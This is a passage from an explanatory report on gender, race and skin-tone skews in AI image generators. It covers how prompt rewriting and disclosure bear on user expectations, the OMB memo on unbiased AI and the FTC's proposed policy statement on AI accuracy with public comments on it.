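Each of the first three percentages comes from 64 pictures. Stable Diffusion XL's overall share was fairly close to an even split, but none of its pictures of a competent person showed a woman.

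Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, found the same thing with jobs. They asked five generators for pictures of a chief executive, a nurse, a software engineer, a teacher and an athlete. For each job, each generator made ten pictures from a plain prompt and ten from a prompt that also asked for diversity, about 500 in total. Four people labelled the pictures, with at least two labelling each one.

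With the plain prompts, the share of women averaged 52 per cent across the 25 combinations of generator and job, but in 15 of them everyone was the same gender. Eight were all men, mostly engineers, executives and athletes, and seven were all women, who were nurses or teachers. A developer looking only at the average might conclude that nothing needed correcting.

The request for diversity raised the average share of women to 75 per cent but did little to mix the sets. Thirteen combinations still had only one gender, now women in every case. Grok 2 went from drawing only men as executives and engineers to drawing only women. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black, and all were still women.

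Ten pictures per combination are too few for exact percentages, and the race figures leave out anyone not labelled Asian, Black or White. But a change from ten men to ten women is very unlikely to be due to chance. The prompt's wording is a likely explanation. The researchers asked for diversity "across the batch", but their published code requests one picture at a time. A model that has no access to the other nine pictures may respond to the word "diversity" by drawing the same unexpected kind of person every time. Software that picks a gender at random before each request would avoid this.

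### Equal numbers, different poses

In the second part of their study, Weinmann and colleagues asked the three generators for 384 portraits of "a man" and 384 of "a woman", so that any remaining difference had to be in how the people looked. Software measured how much of the picture the face filled and how far the head tilted. The researchers measured smiles by the curve of the lips.

Men's faces filled 13 per cent of the picture on average and women's 10 per cent. Women's heads tilted by 7.7 degrees and men's by 5.6. Among people who smiled, women smiled more broadly. Psychologists have linked all three features to how dominant or competent a person seems, and Weinmann and colleagues see the women's smaller faces, greater head tilt and broader smiles as signs of lower status.

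DALL·E 3 showed all three differences, but Stable Diffusion XL showed none in face size, and Midjourney showed none in head tilt and almost never drew a smile. The two-degree difference in head tilt is small, and the study did not test whether viewers notice it.

Accuracy is no easier to define for poses than for numbers. Earlier research found that women also smile more than men in real photographs, from yearbooks to online profiles, so a generator that reproduces this difference may be representing portraits accurately. Someone who thinks those photographs reflect unequal expectations of women would want the generator to depart from them. Counting women can't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept the same 384 men and 384 women.

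### Skin tone and income

Balancing the number of people of each race matters less if their skin colour in the images depends on how rich they are. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, asked three generators for identity-card portraits of people in 210 occupations. Each prompt said that the person came from a high-income or a low-income family, and none mentioned skin colour. They kept 2,515 portraits after discarding failed images.

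GPT-5 mini graded each face on the Monk skin tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). In a test on photographs of real people, its grades were off by 0.93 points on average, compared with 1.46 for 60 human volunteers. Its accuracy on generated faces is unknown.

| Generator | Average skin tone, high income | Average skin tone, low income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 |
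| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 |
| Grok 2 | 4.26 | 5.06 |

Overall, 96.4 per cent of the people from high-income families had skin in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69.4 per cent of those from low-income families. None of Gemini's high-income people had darker skin. Both versions of the prompt named the same occupations, so the jobs can't explain the gap. Asking for a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up seemed to reduce the gap slightly, but this may be due to chance.

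Maurya and colleagues explain that skin colour and income are linked in many societies, so some difference might be accurate for a particular country. Most of these prompts didn't name a country, although a few job titles hinted at a place. The researchers don't propose a correct distribution.

About 17 per cent of all the portraits showed someone with darker skin, and roughly nine in ten of those came from the low-income prompts. If a developer doubled the number of darker-skinned people without changing that pattern, most of the additional people would come from poor families. To remove the link between skin tone and income, the developer would have to give both income groups the same mix of skin tones. If about 17 per cent of the people in each group had darker skin, the overall share would not change.

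## What users expect and whether they are told

Critics of correction object that developers adjust outputs without users' consent. Whether a hidden adjustment misleads users depends on what they expect. A hidden instruction to vary the people shown misleads users who think an image generator only reproduces what it learned from its training pictures, but it may not mislead those who expect a finished product that gives useful and varied pictures.

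### What users can see

Only programmers can see revised prompts, and each one explains only a single picture. If someone asks for "a doctor" and the revised prompt describes a South Asian woman, whoever reads it learns where the doctor's appearance came from, but not how often the system would have chosen someone else. Any written rule behind the choice would be in the system prompt. Neither the revised prompt nor the system prompt would record a change the developer made through training.

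| Reason for who appears | Visible in the revised prompt | Visible in the system prompt | Visible in published test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to vary people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewriting model trained to vary people | Yes | No | Yes |
| Image model trained on more varied pictures | No | No | Yes |
| Image model's learned default, left alone | No | No | Yes |

In every case, test results show the outcome but not the cause, so a reader of OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o can't tell whether the company aimed for them.

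### What people want from an open prompt

Researchers have rarely asked people directly what they expect when they type "a person", or whether they think the developer has adjusted the result. "Expect" also has several meanings. Someone may predict that a picture of a nurse will show a woman, wish it showed a man, and have no idea what the company does to its model. The dispute over consent is about what users believe the company does, but most studies measure what they predict or prefer.

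For *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, researchers interviewed 17 people for an hour each in 2025. They chose them for variety from 239 people who responded to posts on Reddit. Participants described or sketched what they imagined for prompts such as "a photo of a French person", then saw pictures from three generators without knowing that AI had made them. In a quicker second round, participants compared pictures from nine original prompts with pictures from versions of those prompts rewritten to reduce stereotypes.

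Participants valued inclusive pictures, but often found the stereotyped ones more recognisable and closer to what they expected. Rewriting reduced stereotypes by 51 to 69 per cent on the researchers' index, depending on the type of prompt. It also often made the pictures more generic, so people who preferred the originals may have wanted detail rather than stereotypes. About a third of the study's 100 prompts named a nationality, and people may want different things from a prompt for "a French person" than from one for "a person".

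*POET* (2025), a study of software that widens the range of pictures a prompt produces, found a similar conflict. How much participants valued variety depended on what they expected and what they were making, and more variety sometimes made pictures less realistic or less faithful to the prompt. Some participants who saw stereotyped or unwanted results told the model what to leave out, but models failed to follow these instructions, so users who notice a default may not be able to change it.

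The experiment by Shaw and colleagues comes closer to testing hidden correction, and it found that hidden rewriting left students feeling less in control. But it is weak evidence about users in general, because it had so few students and the task rewarded variety.

### Whether people notice a skew

People can recognise a skew when someone shows it to them. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) used Stable Diffusion XL to make large sets of portraits for 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". They lined up the faces and took the median value of each pixel to make one composite portrait per prompt. They then showed either the composites or a conventional table of data to 291 Americans, a sample representative of the population by gender, age, race and politics.

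Both groups recognised large skews in gender and skin tone, and those who saw the portraits did so much faster. Afterwards, both groups trusted AI outputs moderately less and were less inclined to believe that AI treats demographic groups equally. This suggests that many participants had not expected such skews, although some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted after seeing evidence of bias.

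Median portraits can exaggerate a skew. Wherever the men's and women's pictures differ clearly, the median falls within the range of the larger group, so a set of 100 pictures with 60 men can look as male as a set with only men. The experiment also did not test whether people would notice a skew while making their own pictures one at a time.

Ding and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 55 per cent of respondents were extremely or very concerned about AI bias. This doesn't show what they expect developers to do, because someone worried about a learned default and someone worried about Gemini's corrections could both have given that answer.

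The evidence that people want developers to be open is clearer. Three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), cite a finding from *Who Controls the Conversation?* that 89 per cent of participants supported some level of transparency about system prompts. But a person can want to see an instruction and still approve of it, so the finding doesn't show that hidden corrections contradict what most users expect.

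### What US agencies may buy

Under US government purchasing rules, access to information counts as a form of consent. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in memo M-26-04 how to apply the two principles of Executive Order 14319, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

OMB's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) keeps the order's exception for ideological judgements that users prompt or can readily access, but does not define "readily accessible". A published system prompt might qualify, though many users would not know to look for it.

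Agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary card describing the model, system or data
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, bias test results, the kinds of output that filters block, and details of training that affects factual accuracy. It can also ask about changes the developer made to comply with the rules of any other government, including those of US states.

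Disclosing system prompts is optional, although they are an obvious place to look for a written rule about who appears in the output. Summary cards may not include such a rule, since OpenAI's two 2026 cards for ChatGPT Images have no section on the subject. OMB also doesn't require agencies to pass the documents on to the employees who use the model.

New contracts must include the requirements, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where feasible. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract. National security systems are exempt. The memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

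The memo has limited reach over image tools, because agencies buying software that generates images or voices must use the guidance only "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request.

Prompt revision makes this boundary unclear. The model that generates the image may not be a language model, but the one that rewrites the prompt is, and agencies must request information about language models inside other software. An instruction to specify each person's descent could therefore fall under the stricter rules even though its effect appears in an image. OMB did not address this case.

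The memo covers language models, including the stories they write, but only its ideological neutrality principle clearly applies to stories. The truth-seeking principle covers requests for factual information or analysis, not requests for bedtime stories. OMB did not explain when a character's race or gender would count as an ideological judgement under the neutrality principle.

### The FTC's theory of deception

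In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a related policy statement for products sold to the public (FTC, 2026). The statement addresses AI companies that steer their systems towards undisclosed ideological aims. President Trump had ordered the agency to write it, partly to challenge state laws that he said could force models to alter truthful outputs.

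Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, explains the reasoning:

1. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to do what users ask for or would expect, within technical limits.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect truthful and accurate outputs.
3. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards other aims, without adequately disclosing this, may be deceiving its customers. Trying to comply with a state law is no defence.

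One of the FTC's examples is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". Hallucinations, a model's ordinary factual mistakes, do not in themselves count as deception, because they come from technical limits rather than a design decision.

The proposed remedy is disclosure. According to an extract reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company would have to make clear that it prioritises aims other than those users requested or would expect. Arnold & Porter adds that the notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change people's expectations. A line in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising contradicts, might not be enough.

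This standard is harder to meet than OMB's. The DALL·E 3 system card disclosed OpenAI's prompt rewriting, and a federal agency could accept a card like that as part of the required documents, but most people have probably never read one.

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not in force. Its Federal Register entry listed no effective date at the end of August 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Another law firm's analysis, BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. A final version would indicate which cases the FTC wants to bring, but courts would decide whether its theory is right.

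### Whether companies promised an unadjusted model

The FTC's argument depends on what companies have promised. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees with the FTC that a company's motive doesn't excuse deception, that a notice hidden in fine print is inadequate, and that the agency should treat deliberate steering differently from hallucinations. But he argues that the agency has inferred a promise from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which the law normally treats as harmless exaggeration.

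The FTC's 1983 policy on deception requires outside evidence of an implied promise that isn't clear from an advertisement, such as a survey of how customers understood it. Sayyed says the agency's main evidence is a figure showing that, more than 90 per cent of the time, people accept AI outputs without checking the facts. That figure may show that people rely on AI, but it doesn't show what they think its developers designed it to do. People could trust a system and still expect it to balance accuracy with safety, tone and other aims, and the FTC accepts that users often expect this balance.

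Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make a similar objection. They point out that the agency cites no survey or complaint data, and that companies advertise their chatbots differently. xAI presents Grok as "truth-seeking" and unfiltered, while Anthropic describes Claude as safe, accurate and secure. A customer who has seen both advertisements has some reason to think developers make different choices.

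The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia reject the idea that models are neutral until someone adjusts them. In their joint comment (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026), they list the choices that influence every output, including the training data, fine-tuning and later updates. They argue that correcting a bias in the data can make a product more accurate, and cite a genetic test that worked less well for patients who weren't white because most of the data came from white people. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, also denies in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

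The attorneys general are right that no commercial model is untouched, but this doesn't fully answer the FTC. Users could know that training data is imperfect and still assume that the developer hasn't added a social aim. The attorneys general reply that consumers may already expect companies to correct biases and obey laws against discrimination, but they cite no survey for this either. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, says that many people think developers should build AI to treat people fairly, but people can think this without believing that developers do so.

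The argument about obeying the law is also much stronger for hiring software than for image generators, because the laws these comments discuss mostly concern decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Those laws give users reason to expect that a hiring tool won't reject applicants for being older, but little reason to expect any particular mix of faces when they ask for a picture of "a person".

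A survey could test the FTC's claim about expectations. Researchers could show people an ordinary advertisement for an image generator, ask whether they think the generator adds details about race or gender to open prompts, and then tell half of them that it does. The law on deception also requires that the information matter to customers, and it would if the people who were told became much less willing to use the product.

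### Pictures and stories under the proposal

The proposed statement applies to companies that market AI systems, which is broad enough to include sellers of image generators and fiction-writing software. But Arnold & Porter's examples concern factual answers and decisions in fields such as employment and health care, where "accuracy" has a clearer meaning.

Sayyed argues that many requests, such as one for a persuasive essay, have no single best answer. He would limit the FTC's theory to what people can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. Under this rule, a hidden instruction that changed "a historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" could count as deceptive, because the system ignored a constraint the user stated. A varied set of pictures for "a person" would break no stated constraint.

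Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think accuracy makes no sense when applied to a language model's behaviour as a whole. They write that, in the strictest technical sense, a model is accurate when it matches the probabilities of the language it learned from. A model could do this perfectly and still misrepresent the world. If most of its training stories about surgeons used "he", it would be accurate in this sense to write mostly about male surgeons, whatever the actual proportion of men in the profession.

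The FTC's exception for technical limits also treats a learned default and a correction differently. If a generator draws almost only white people because of its training data, the company has not necessarily steered it, so it may have nothing to disclose. If the company adds an instruction to vary people's race, it may need a prominent notice. Yet either product could surprise a user who expected the pictures to resemble the world's population.

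The attorneys general raise a similar problem with hallucinations. They say that as the technology improves, errors now caused by technical limits may come to depend on developers' choices. The same could apply to defaults, because the original skew is harder to describe as a technical limit once a developer can easily change who appears.

Sayyed also objects that the FTC's examples all concern aims associated with the left, such as "equity", while the proposal exempts some safety and cybersecurity limits. An undisclosed safety refusal also keeps users from getting what they asked for. He wants one rule for every undisclosed aim, requiring evidence in each case that customers expected something else. Under that rule, a company that secretly made its pictures less varied would face the same test as one that secretly made them more varied.

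### Free speech and the wording of a notice

Several groups argue that the proposal would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The ACLU compares a developer's decisions about what a model should generate to an editor's decisions about what to publish. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers, with a federal agency deciding which ones had put ideology before accuracy. They add that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers about climate science or vaccines.

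These arguments rely heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as protected expression. Sayyed, who shares the concern, notes that the court did not decide whether the same protection covers AI training. The ACLU also limits its argument: it considers pictures and text to be expression in many cases, but regards using AI to choose job applicants as conduct that governments may regulate.

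Some conservative and free-market groups share the FTC's wider concerns without endorsing the whole proposal. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) that conflicting state laws are a problem but opposes federal "algorithmic speech policing". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue, but its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the FTC has overlooked something significant by concentrating on companies that manipulate outputs or misrepresent what their systems can do.

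Not all of the critics oppose disclosure. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF distinguish between stating a fact and making a company condemn itself. An image generator could display the notice "When a prompt doesn't specify race, this system chooses one at random," which describes how the product works. Requiring a notice that the company "puts ideology before accuracy" would make the company accept the government's side of a political argument, and users would learn less about the picture from it.

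The three groups suggest that a law could require developers to publish their system prompts. They argue that courts might accept this because developers would not have to write anything new. Such a law would have exposed OpenAI's written rule about equal probabilities for different descents. It would not reveal a correction made through training or warn users about a learned default.

A notice beside the picture could cover all of these cases. It could read, "You didn't specify this person's race or gender, so the system chose them." The developer would not have to explain whether the choice came from training data, fine-tuning or a hidden instruction, and the user would know which details to change. But the notice would not show how often the system makes the same choice, which users could learn only from published test results.
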